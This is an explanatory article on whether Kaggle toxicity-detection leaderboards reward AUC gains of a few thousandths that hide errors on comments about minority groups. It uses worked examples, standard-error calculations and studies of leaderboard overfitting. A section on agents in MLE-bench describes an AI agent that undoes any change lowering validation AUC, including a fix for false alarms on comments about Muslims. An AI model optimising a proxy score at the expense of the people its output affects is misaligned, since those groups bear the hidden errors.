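# Do toxicity-detection leaderboards reward small AUC gains that hide harm to subgroups?

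## What do toxicity leaderboards measure, and what counts as harm to a subgroup?

A toxicity classifier scores a piece of text, usually an online comment, for how likely readers are to find it abusive. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use the scores to sort comments or hold them back, and AI companies use them to clean training data and test chatbots. Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, has hosted contests to build better classifiers since 2018. Its leaderboards rank entries to the fourth or fifth decimal place on a measure called AUC, or on formulas built from it. A model can score well on AUC even if most of its mistakes are on comments about a few groups of people.

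Much of the vocabulary comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that launched a free scoring service called Perspective API in 2017. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition covers far more than hate speech, including, for example, a string of insults about someone's driving.

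The crowd raters who label the data decide what counts as toxic. According to the description of Unitary's *Detoxify*, a free set of classifiers built on data from three Jigsaw competitions, up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. For the 2019 competition, Jigsaw combined the ratings into a number between 0 and 1 and treated 0.5 or more as toxic, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*.

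*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts Perspective's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and lists the New York Times and Vox Media among its users. According to a Jigsaw press release, the gaming platform FACEIT used the score to issue warnings and bans, which users could appeal to a human moderator. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

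The service closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool. The competition data will outlast the service. Detoxify, which was trained on them, is the most used open alternative, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

### From a score to a decision

A toxicity score affects a comment only after someone chooses a threshold, the score above which a site flags comments, and decides what happens to flagged comments. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for newsroom commenting software, gives a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. The new version appears as normal if it scores below 0.8. If it still scores above 0.8, the software holds it for a moderator to accept or reject.

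Other systems use the score differently. Disqus' *Toxic Mod Filter* helps moderators get to the likely toxic comments first. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) studies AOL's news pages, where an automated system that draws partly on Perspective either publishes a comment for a moderator to check afterwards or holds it until a moderator approves it. The forum software Discourse can automatically flag posts whose scores cross a threshold.

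Toxicity scores have no natural cutoff. A reply to a GitHub question about Detoxify suggested starting at 0.7 and adjusting according to which kind of error the user can better tolerate. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against an artificial dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. A Perspective score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight in ten readers would object.

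A high score also doesn't measure severity. Google Cloud's *Moderating text* explains that "The robot punched me" might score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up". When a comment scores near a threshold, changing a few words can change its category. The Southeast Missourian, a local newspaper, described a comment that moved in and out of its "review before posting" category as the commenter edited it. The phrase "America is an embarrassment" had raised the comment's score.

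### AUC on six comments

Competitions can sidestep the choice of threshold by grading the order in which a model puts the comments. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect ordering gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless ones flagged, as the threshold slides from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it and the probability are the same number.)

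Here are six invented comments with invented scores:

| Comment | Raters' label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Whoever wrote this is a moron." | Toxic | 0.92 |
| "I'm Muslim and I thought the article was fair." | Not toxic | 0.81 |
| "Shut up, you clown." | Toxic | 0.74 |
| "Never met a Muslim who did an honest day's work." | Toxic | 0.40 |
| "The council should fix that damn junction." | Not toxic | 0.22 |
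| "When does the library reopen?" | Not toxic | 0.05 |

Three toxic and three non-toxic comments make nine pairs. The "moron" comment outscores all three harmless ones, which gives three correct pairs. "Shut up, you clown" outscores the junction and the library but loses to the Muslim reader's remark, so it adds two. The slur on Muslims' work habits also beats two and loses one. (A tie would count as half.)

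AUC = (3 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

That calculation used only the order of the scores. If we halve every score, the top comment drops to 0.46 and the bottom one to 0.025, but the same seven pairs are still ranked correctly and AUC is still 0.78. However, a site with its threshold at 0.7 would now flag nothing.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw (2019) regard this independence from the threshold as a strength. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, they argue that people use the same model with many thresholds, or just to sort comments, so a measure tied to one threshold can mislead. That is a fair reason to compare models by AUC, but it means the winning score doesn't describe the decisions made on any particular site.

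The sum also leaves out what the comments are about. Suppose we swap the scores of the Muslim reader's polite remark and the library question, and swap those of the "moron" comment and the slur on Muslims. The slur now scores above every harmless comment, and the polite remark scores below every toxic one. AUC is still 7/9, because the library question scores above the "moron" and "clown" comments, but none of those three comments mentions Muslims.

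### What the two errors do to people

With the original scores and a threshold of 0.7, the site flags three comments. One is the Muslim reader's polite remark, which is a false positive, a harmless comment flagged as toxic. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless comments that the site flags, here one in three. The slur on Muslims scores 0.40 and stays up, which is a false negative, a toxic comment the system misses. Both errors concern Muslims, and the model classifies every other comment correctly.

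Moving the threshold only replaces one error with the other. To allow the polite remark, the site would have to raise the threshold above 0.81, which would also allow "Shut up, you clown".

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after a comment is flagged. If a moderator reviews it, the comment may be delayed by an hour. If the system removes it automatically, harmless speech about a group disappears, often speech by the group's own members. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when AI companies filter training data this way, the resulting models understand those communities less well. A false negative leaves abuse in place for its targets to read, and Hartmann and colleagues link online abuse to worse mental health, violence and marginalised people falling silent.

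Perspective has long made both errors. Jigsaw's own early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. Neither score would reach a threshold of 70% or 80%. But the Black woman's comment starts much closer to the threshold, so a sharp word may push it over when the same word would not push the French man's comment over.

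Researchers at Oxford and three other institutions found both errors in Perspective with a purpose-built test. It wrongly flagged more than four in five comments that denounced hate speech by quoting it or referring to it directly, and it missed 34% of hate speech that used a slur, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Those figures are some years old, but the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues describes the same pattern in later studies, with too many flags on LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs and too few on hate against marginalised groups.

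### Mentioned, writing or reading

"Subgroup" can mean the people a comment mentions, the people who write it or the people who read it. Discussions of bias easily confuse these meanings, and a classifier can be fair under one and unfair under another.

The Jigsaw data use the first sense. Hugging Face's description of the 2019 dataset lists 24 identity columns, including Muslim, black, female and transgender, which record whether a comment mentions the identity. Unitary notes that the competition's evaluation included only the nine identities with more than 500 examples in the test data, which excluded transgender. Comments that do not mention a given identity form its "background". The commenter's own identity does not matter, so an atheist's remark about Muslims belongs to the Muslim subgroup. Borkan and colleagues use the same definition in their subgroup versions of AUC, which compare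 comments that mention an identity with one another or with the background.

A toxicity model can harm writers whose comments contain no identity words. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, and a comment in that dialect about last night's game would count as background for every identity on the list. The published columns contain nothing about the author, so nobody can use them to measure this harm directly. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that Facebook's engineers, who could look at accounts, found in 2019 that an Instagram moderation algorithm was 50% more likely to ban Black users than white users.

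The definition of toxicity is supposed to protect readers, but they disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a classifier to the individual reader improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Barnoy's more recent study drew on a survey in which 863 registered users judged ten real uncivil comments from AOL. The users would have left up 66% of the comments, compared with about half for the professional moderators, and they split almost evenly on one hate-speech comment. Age, gender, education and ethnicity explained very little of whether a user sided with the moderators or with the automated system. Ten comments is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that readers' disagreements always follow group lines.

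### Public and private leaderboards

On Kaggle, an organisation supplies the data and a scoring rule, and anyone can enter. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes the usual procedure. Kaggle releases the test examples without labels, and competitors submit predictions for all of them. The server scores each submission on two parts of the test set, but shows only the public part's score during the contest. Competitors do not know which examples belong to which part. When the contest closes, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the winner. In Jigsaw's 2019 competition, each part held 97,320 comments.

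The split exists because people who can check their score again and again will start fitting their models to the quirks of the examples behind it. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the platform, has a vivid case from a sales-forecasting contest. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because that suited the public period. On the private data some of the public top 100 plummeted, and teams that had left their forecasts alone rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. (In a contest scored by AUC the trick would be pointless, since multiplying every score by 1.05 leaves the order as it was. Competitors can still try many models and keep whichever happens to order the public comments best.)

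Such collapses seem to be unusual. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of this kind of overfitting. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of them Kaggle staff, take this result to mean that public standings predict the private rank order very well (*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, 2025). That goes further than the study, which compared only scores. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out rank changes because chance alone can reorder entries when many have nearly equal scores. They also left analysis of the statistical uncertainty in AUC contests to later work.

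The toxicity contests produced nearly equal scores. The top score in Jigsaw's 2018 competition was 0.98856, from a combination of several models, and Unitary's much simpler Detoxify model reaches 0.98636.

Three questions determine whether leaderboards like that one reward the wrong thing, and each needs its own evidence. Is a gap of 0.002 a real difference between models, or would another sample of comments reverse it? If it is real, do the higher-ranked models also treat comments about different groups more evenly? And does the ranking rule influence which models people build and use, since a leaderboard can do little harm if nobody acts on it?

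## How does a Kaggle leaderboard shape which model is chosen?

Jigsaw's first toxicity contest on Kaggle, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, ran in early 2018 and drew 4,539 teams. Jigsaw supplied 159,571 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A comment could carry any combination of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Most comments carry none, and *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), which still uses the dataset as a test, reports an average of 0.2 labels per comment. Competitors predicted the probability of each label for a separate set of comments, and Kaggle ranked the teams by a single score calculated from those predictions.

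### A leak and a new metric

The leaderboard score was at first log loss, which is calculated from the predicted probability itself. For a toxic comment, the penalty is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, if the model predicted 0.9, and about 0.80 if it predicted 0.45.

Part of the data then turned out to be public already. Jigsaw had to collect and label a new test set, and the contest ran a month longer, according to *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, a blog post by Sijun He, whose team finished in the top 1%. The new comments were a slightly different mix from the training data, and log loss is a poor metric under such a shift. If the new set contained fewer toxic comments, say, a team could lower all its probabilities and move up the leaderboard with the same model. Sijun He recalls teams concentrating on "silly post-processing" to improve their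 scores.

On 30 January 2018 Kaggle switched to AUC, which ignores the scale of the scores. It calculated one AUC for each label and averaged the six:

Score = (AUC toxic + AUC severe toxic + AUC obscene + AUC threat + AUC insult + AUC identity hate) / 6

Each label counts for a sixth of the score, however rare it is. A team that raised its AUC on threats by 0.006 and changed nothing else would raise its overall score by 0.001.

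The switch fixed the problem Kaggle had, but the formula didn't account for whom a comment was about, and the data had no labels for that either. The identity hate label marked comments that attacked people for who they are, so a harmless remark that mentioned gay people had no labels, just like an argument about citations. Jigsaw added identity labels in 2019, along with a score that used them.

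People already knew that Perspective sometimes gave such remarks high scores. This drew criticism in 2017, and Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* traces the whole Kaggle series back to that criticism.

### Hundreds of teams in two thousandths

The final scores were very close together. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, list the medal cut-offs on the private leaderboard, shown here with the winning score:

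| Position | Private score | Place among 4,539 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.98856 | 1st |
| Gold cut-off | 0.9874 | 19th |
| Silver cut-off | 0.9867 | Top 5%, about 227th |
| Bronze cut-off | 0.9864 | Top 10%, about 454th |
| Median | 0.9808 | About 2,270th |

About 450 teams scored between the bronze cut-off and the winner, a range of 0.0022 AUC. More than 200 of them fell between the bronze and silver cut-offs, which were 0.0003 apart. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists the cut-offs to three decimal places, so bronze and silver both appear as 0.986.

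One student team's result shows this crowding. In *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues report a private score of 0.9858. Their slides describe them as "not that far from the top", but they ranked 1,074th. They missed a bronze medal by only 0.0006, with about 620 teams in between.

Near the top of the AUC range, a small gain can mean a large relative drop in ranking errors. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the share of comment pairs a model puts in the wrong order, averaged over the six labels. This share was 1.9% for the median team and 1.1% for the winner, so the winner made about 40% fewer ranking errors. Between bronze and gold, though, the share only falls from 1.36% to 1.26%, and the ranking doesn't show whether a gap that small would persist in a new sample of comments.

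### How teams gained the last thousandths

In Sijun He's account, the team's best single model, a neural network that reads a comment word by word, scored 0.9857 on the private leaderboard, too low for a bronze medal. So the team trained about 35 models and combined their predictions by stacking, in which two further models learn how much weight to give each one. To keep these second-layer models from giving too much weight to models that had memorised their training comments, the team split the data into ten parts and took the predictions for each part from models that weren't trained on it. Averaging the two second-layer models gave 0.9872. The extra 0.0015 put the team above the bronze and silver cutoffs, 0.0002 short of gold.

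Stacking works best when the models make different mistakes, so a weak model can still be worth including. The team's best tree-based model scored 0.9792, worse than the median entry, but tree-based models got about a tenth of the weight in one of the two stacks. The team also wrote a script of more than 400 lines to clean up misspellings, emojis and obscene drawings made of punctuation, but found that it had no real effect on the score.

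A gold medallist gave a similar recipe in *Kaggle NLP Competition*, on the fast.ai forum. The recipe combined seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to several neural networks. The medallist's own validation score matched the leaderboard score to the fourth digit, so the medallist could choose between blends without using up submissions.

The winning team added machine translation. It translated each comment into French, German and Spanish and then back into English, which produced rough paraphrases that could keep the original labels. Sijun He reproduces the team's own comparison for one network:

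| Use of the translations | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9862 |
| In training only | 0.9867 |
| In testing only, averaging the scores of the paraphrases | 0.9865 |
| In both | 0.9874 |

The gain of 0.0012 is larger than the whole distance from bronze to gold.

The winners also used pseudo-labelling. They ran their model on the unlabelled test comments, added those comments to the training set with the predictions as labels, and trained again. This raised their score from 0.9880 to 0.9885. Pseudo-labelling is a recognised way to adapt a model when the test data differ from the training data, as they did here. But it also fits the model to the same comments that decide the ranking, whereas a news site can retrain only on comments it has already received.

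The ranking did not depend on a model's size, speed or upkeep, so a thirty-sixth model was worth training if it added 0.0001 to the score. Sijun He suggests that the team's simplest model, a linear classifier built on word counts, might have made the better product. It scored 0.9821, trained much faster than the neural networks and was easy to deploy. It was also the only one of the team's models to do better on the private leaderboard than on the public one.

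The same incentives discouraged teams from correcting bias. A team that suspected its model gave high scores to polite comments mentioning gay people would first have had to find those comments itself, since the data didn't mark them. It would then have had to spend days on a correction that affected a small share of the test set and might slightly lower AUC on the rest. A team that spent those days training more models could expect to move up the leaderboard.

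Teams were free to check how their models handled comments about minorities, but the contest gave them no reason to. Some of the general improvements may have helped with those comments too, but the 2018 scores can't show whether they did. The scores also don't show that the top teams' models were worse for any group than lower-ranked models were.

### What the competition gave everyone else

There is still a good case for holding contests like this, partly because they give beginners a decent baseline. During the contest, Jeremy Howard, a well-known teacher of machine learning, published a notebook that anyone could copy, with a linear model that scored 0.9770 on the public leaderboard. Sijun He's team tuned that model to score 0.9821, which on its own would have beaten the median entry.

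Methods also spread quickly. One group opened a public GitHub repository for its solution on 4 January 2018, while the contest was still running, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code (Ecosyste.ms, *Open solution to the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*). The winners later wrote up their approach and measured how much each part had contributed, which companies selling moderation software rarely do. Mulyukov and colleagues joined late and improved their score from 0.9031, with a logistic regression, to 0.9858. In their slides, they list the winners' pseudo-labelling trick as a lesson for next time.

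The data have stayed in use longer than any other part of the contest. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, published eight years after the contest, tests a new kind of language model on 1,500 of the Wikipedia comments, taken from the labelled training set. According to the paper, most published results also use that set. This makes the work easy to repeat, but those results and the Kaggle leaderboard are measured on different comments, so a difference of 0.001 between a paper's score and a medal cut-off may have nothing to do with the models.

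Researchers who reuse the data get six labels for kinds of abuse but none for who is mentioned. The customary score can be calculated without that information.

### Detoxify

Few websites would want to run 35 models to filter their comments. Unitary says it wanted to build something user-friendly, and its Detoxify uses only one model per contest. For the 2018 contest, Unitary took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it further on the Wikipedia comments. This model scored 0.98636, which is 0.0022 behind the winner and equal to the bronze cut-off to four decimal places.

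A model can win a leaderboard and hardly be used, but the Kaggle competition still influenced Unitary's Detoxify. Unitary tried several language models and found that the best were the ones Kaggle's top teams had already recommended. For the 2019 contest, which scored bias directly, it modelled its training method on the second-placed entry. The competition influenced later software more through advice about which models and training methods score well than through the winning entry.

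Detoxify's documentation also has a table that lists each model's score beside the top score in its Kaggle contest. The scores are 0.93639 and 0.94734 for 2019, and 0.91655 and 0.9536 for 2020, with a warning that the two 2020 scores come from different data. A developer comparing libraries can quickly see that the 2018 model comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the top score in its contest.

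It is harder to guess from the table how the model treats an actual comment. In Unitary's own example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.70%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". For a moderator, the fourth decimal place in the table is less useful than the documentation's warning that the models tend to react to swear words and insults whatever the writer's tone, including when people are joking about themselves. The documentation says this could lead to bias against vulnerable minorities.

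People still download the models in large numbers, although the library dates from 2020. In July 2026, Unitary's Hugging Face page for the 2019 model showed 74,822 downloads over the previous month. That count excludes the other two models and any downloads from GitHub, which Unitary recommends because the Hugging Face versions currently give different results. But one user's automated tests can download a model hundreds of times, so the count is a poor measure of how many sites rely on the model.

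### AI agents and the same medals

The 2018 cut-offs are also still used, now to test AI agents. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 old Kaggle contests, including the toxicity challenge, into a benchmark for OpenAI. An agent receives the task description and the data, then has up to 24 hours to write code, train models and produce a file of predictions. The benchmark scores the file with the contest's own metric and awards any medal a human team would have won with that score on the private leaderboard.

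The main score on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. The *MLE-bench* page asks developers to repeat each test at least three times because agents' results vary a lot. In 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9% of contests. By early 2026 the leader had reached 77.78%, according to Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, and 90.91% on the 22 simpler contests, which include the toxicity one.

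Several groups published results on the toxicity task in 2026. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) describes an agent that writes down lessons from each contest and reads them before the next. It won a bronze medal with a score of 0.98653. One lesson it used, from an older contest about insults, was to start from DeBERTa, a language model that did not exist in 2018.

That agent improves its solution step by step and undoes any change that lowers its validation score. The human competitors of 2018 could overlook bias, but they could also choose to correct it and accept a slightly lower score, which this agent's procedure doesn't allow. For example, it would undo a change that stopped false alarms on comments about Muslims if that change lowered AUC by 0.0001.

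Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, report a gold medal with an AUC of 0.98750. Their three confirmation runs scored 0.98723 (silver), 0.98750 (gold) and 0.98701 (silver), so less than 0.0005 separated the gold run from either silver run. The developers could also see their grades between development runs and adjust the system, so they present their medals as a record of what they achieved, not as the success rate of an agent working without that feedback.

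In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 18 submissions to the toxicity task with agents built on a small, 9-billion-parameter model. None won a medal, and the average for each search method fell between the 7th and 21st percentiles of the human teams. They prefer percentiles to medals, which they describe as all or nothing, and cite earlier work that found medal thresholds amplify noise. But they acknowledge that percentiles also jump where human scores are close together. On the toxicity leaderboard, an agent could move from the middle to the top tenth by raising its score by 0.0056.

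The comparison with people is also questionable. Fang and colleagues object that the human scores were achieved with weaker hardware and older algorithms, and that MLE-bench often splits the data differently from the original contest. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents have newer technology. Even so, the cut-offs remain the standard target. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) still bases its goal for each contest on the gold rank on the old private leaderboard.

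MLE-bench measures agents, and Chan and colleagues suggest using it to judge how much machine-learning work AI systems can do on their own. The toxicity classifier is a by-product, and none of this puts a biased filter on anyone's website. The longer-term worry is that agents will carry what they learn here into other work. An agent like Kim and colleagues' takes its notes from one text-classification job to the next, and its notes from this one are about what raises the average of six AUCs.

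## Is a gain of a few thousandths of AUC a real difference?

Gold and bronze in the 2018 toxicity contest were 0.0010 AUC apart. Both scores came from one set of Wikipedia comments, and another set collected in the same way would have given every model a slightly different score. The medals reflect a real difference if scores typically shift by 0.0001 from one set to another, but are mostly due to chance if scores shift by 0.01.

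### About 200 threats

Statisticians measure this shift with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a model's AUC on one sample and the AUC it would get on an unlimited supply of similar comments. A common estimate comes from Hanley and McNeil, who published it in 1982 for use in radiology. For a model with an AUC of A, tested on P comments that have a label and N comments that don't:

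SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N) )

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen comments with the label both outscore one without it. Q₂ is the chance that one comment with the label outscores two without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate both from the AUC alone:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Threat was the rarest of the six labels in 2018. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts 689 threats in the Wikipedia data. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 scored test comments, so if threats were equally common in both, the test set had about 200. For a model with an AUC of 0.99 on threats:

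Q₁ − A² = 0.98020 − 0.98010 = 0.00010

Q₂ − A² = 0.98503 − 0.98010 = 0.00493

SE ≈ √(0.00493 / 200) ≈ 0.005

The other terms almost vanish because the test set has more than 63,000 comments that aren't threats. The precision of the threat AUC therefore depends on the 200 threats, and doubling the number of other comments would barely improve the estimate.

The threat AUC makes up a sixth of the leaderboard score, so its error alone causes an error of about 0.0008 in that score, compared with a gap of 0.0010 between gold and bronze. If a model ranks one threat in the middle of the other comments instead of at the top, the threat AUC falls by 0.5/200, or 0.0025, and the leaderboard score falls by 0.0004, which is more than the 0.0003 gap between silver and bronze.

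The same calculation for the other five labels gives the average a standard error of about 0.0011, if the six errors are independent. They probably aren't, since many comments have several labels, and that would make the error larger. Kaggle also based the private ranking on only part of the test set. The range within two standard errors of the bronze cut-off is about 0.984 to 0.989, which includes the winning score.

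Identity subgroups can be even smaller. A 20,000-comment test set in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) has 83 comments in its Jewish group.

### Two models, one set of comments

The medals depend less on luck than those figures suggest, because an error of 0.0011 applies to one model's score on its own, whereas a ranking compares models that have scored the same comments. If the test set contains several veiled threats that no model detects, every team's AUC falls and the gaps between teams hardly change.

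The standard error of a gap therefore depends on r, the correlation between the two models' errors:

SE of the gap = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Here is what that means for two models that each have a standard error of 0.0011. The correlations are invented.

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Size of a 0.0010 gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
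| 0.98 | 0.0002 | 4.5 |

Researchers conventionally call a gap of about two standard errors or more statistically significant. The AUC gap between bronze and gold could be noise or much larger than noise would explain, depending on how similar the models' mistakes are.

High correlations are likely in a contest. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined the 50 best entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They split the private test data at random 20 times and found that the entries' scores mostly rose and fell together. They concluded that the best entries used related methods and failed on roughly the same examples. Many of the toxicity teams also used related methods, blending the same few families of model.

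Two standard methods take the correlation into account. For each threat, DeLong's test calculates the share of non-threats that each model scores lower, and for each non-threat, the share of threats that each model scores higher. It then estimates the error of the gap from how those shares vary together. The bootstrap, which needs less theory, draws comments at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates both models' AUCs on that set, records the gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the gaps are all above zero, the better model's lead is unlikely to be chance. The bootstrap suits the 2018 score well because all six AUCs can be calculated on each new set.

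Both methods need every model's score for every comment, but Kaggle's public archive has only the overall scores. Roelofs and colleagues give this as the reason they couldn't calculate error bars for AUC contests. Outsiders therefore can't determine whether the gold-medal entries of 2018 were really better than the bronze ones.

People with the full data have run such checks for other contests. In the 2014 Higgs boson contest, nearly 2,000 people competed to pick out signs of the particle in physics data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that later bootstrap studies found the winner's first place was secure. Second and third could have swapped places, but both were well ahead of fourth.

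The results of the photo contest were less clear. Blum and Hardt took the ten best entries on the public leaderboard and used a paired test on the 8,400 private examples to compare the first with each of the others. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first. The other seven may still have been slightly worse, because the test could have missed small differences.

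That correction matters more as more teams compete. Suppose 450 teams had equally good models, and each team's score varied independently with a standard error of about 0.0003. By chance alone, the top team would score about three standard errors, or 0.0009, above the average.

### When a real gain is too small to matter

A paired test only shows whether a gain is larger than random variation in the sample of comments would explain. It resamples the same comments, so it can't show whether the gain would hold for next year's comments or on a different site. It also doesn't show whether a moderator would notice the gain.

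Suppose a news site tests two models on 100,000 comments, of which 8,000 are toxic. The old model has an AUC of 0.975 and the new one 0.976. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, each has a standard error of about 0.0012. If their errors have a correlation of 0.97, the standard error of the gap is 0.0003. The gain of 0.001 is more than three times that. Equally good models would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand tests, so the new model is better, at least on comments like these.

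Suppose the site gets 1,000 comments a day, 80 of them toxic. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless comments flagged, so an extra 0.001 raises that curve by an average of 0.1 percentage points. If the gain is even along the curve, the new model catches one more toxic comment every 12 or 13 days for the same number of false alarms. Few sites would switch to a slower or more expensive model for a gain that small.

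The gain may not be even along the curve, though, and the AUC would still be 0.976. If all of the gain falls where the site flags fewer than 5% of harmless comments, the curve rises there by an average of two percentage points. That could mean catching one or two more toxic comments every day, which might matter to a busy moderator. If all of it falls where the site would have to flag half its harmless comments, no sensible site would benefit.

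Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, warn that any trivial effect can be statistically significant with enough data. They favour superiority testing, a stricter approach in which a new method has to beat the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. For the news site, the gain plus or minus two standard errors ranges from 0.0004 to 0.0016. This range excludes zero, so the new model passes the ordinary test, but it would fail a superiority test with a margin of 0.005.

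Anyone running a superiority test on AUC still has to decide how large a margin is worth having, which depends on the site's threshold and comment volume. The 2018 contest set no such margin, so a lead of 0.00001 was enough to move up a place.

### Learning from the leaderboard

Competitors also see their public scores during a contest and can use them to choose what to submit next. One contestant in the Higgs competition automated this, according to *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023). The contestant's computer submitted slightly altered versions of a model five times a day, the maximum allowed. One version got a high score by luck and took first place on the public leaderboard, but the contestant came seventh on the private one (or eighth, in the 2020 account).

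Blum and Hardt show that a competitor can climb a public leaderboard without building a model. The competitor submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels. By luck, about half of the sets get slightly more than half of the public answers right. The competitor keeps those sets and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each set is right slightly more often than wrong on the public answers, so the vote is right more often still. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The final entry scored well above chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the rest. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it.

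Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.0005, a team on 0.9860 that submitted a model worth 0.9862 would see 0.9860 again and learn very little about the test set. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the paired difference between the new entry and the best so far. They describe this loose standard as a rule of thumb, partly because it doesn't correct for the number of times a team tries. It still kept score inflation small in their simulated attack, whereas Kaggle's usual system, which reported scores to five decimal places, let inflation grow quickly.

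The Ladder would have needed some adaptation for Jigsaw's contests, because it averages per-example errors and AUC depends on pairs of examples. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) tests versions of the Ladder that use the bootstrap. According to the paper, the key practical question is how many submissions an organiser can safely allow.

When Blum and Hardt replayed all 1,785 valid submissions to the photo contest through the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed, because the contest had shown little overfitting to begin with. A few entries in the top ten moved by a place or two, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

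### How well scores hold up

Most of the evidence from real contests also suggests little overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues found little in their study of 120 Kaggle contests, 40 of which used AUC. In most of those 40, public and private scores matched closely, and the exceptions tended to have explanations, such as a public set that differed from the private one. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) found no substantial overfitting in six contests to the data that competitors used to check their own models, a result it calls somewhat surprising. It suggests that the public leaderboard may have helped, because competitors could see from a drop in their score there that they were fitting their own data too closely.

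This is good evidence against the idea that leaderboard gains are mostly fake, but it is too coarse to establish that a gain of 0.001 is real. In the contests that used accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues describe the possible overfitting among top entries as typically under one percentage point. Accuracy and AUC are different scales, but one percentage point is large when medals depend on a tenth of one. They also saw more signs of overfitting as they looked for smaller effects. In the four contests they examined most closely, the gaps between public and private scores were least consistent with chance among the top 10% of entries.

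Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this kind of overfitting. The 2018 toxicity test set had six times that many, but the suggestion comes from contests scored by accuracy, where every example counts equally. In the threat column, nearly all the uncertainty in AUC comes from about 200 comments.

Their method also assumes that competitors couldn't fit their models to the private data. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that people could do so by using the unlabelled test examples, but they assume it was rare. The winners of the 2018 toxicity contest did it with pseudo-labelling. Any advantage from that would show up in both the public and private scores, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

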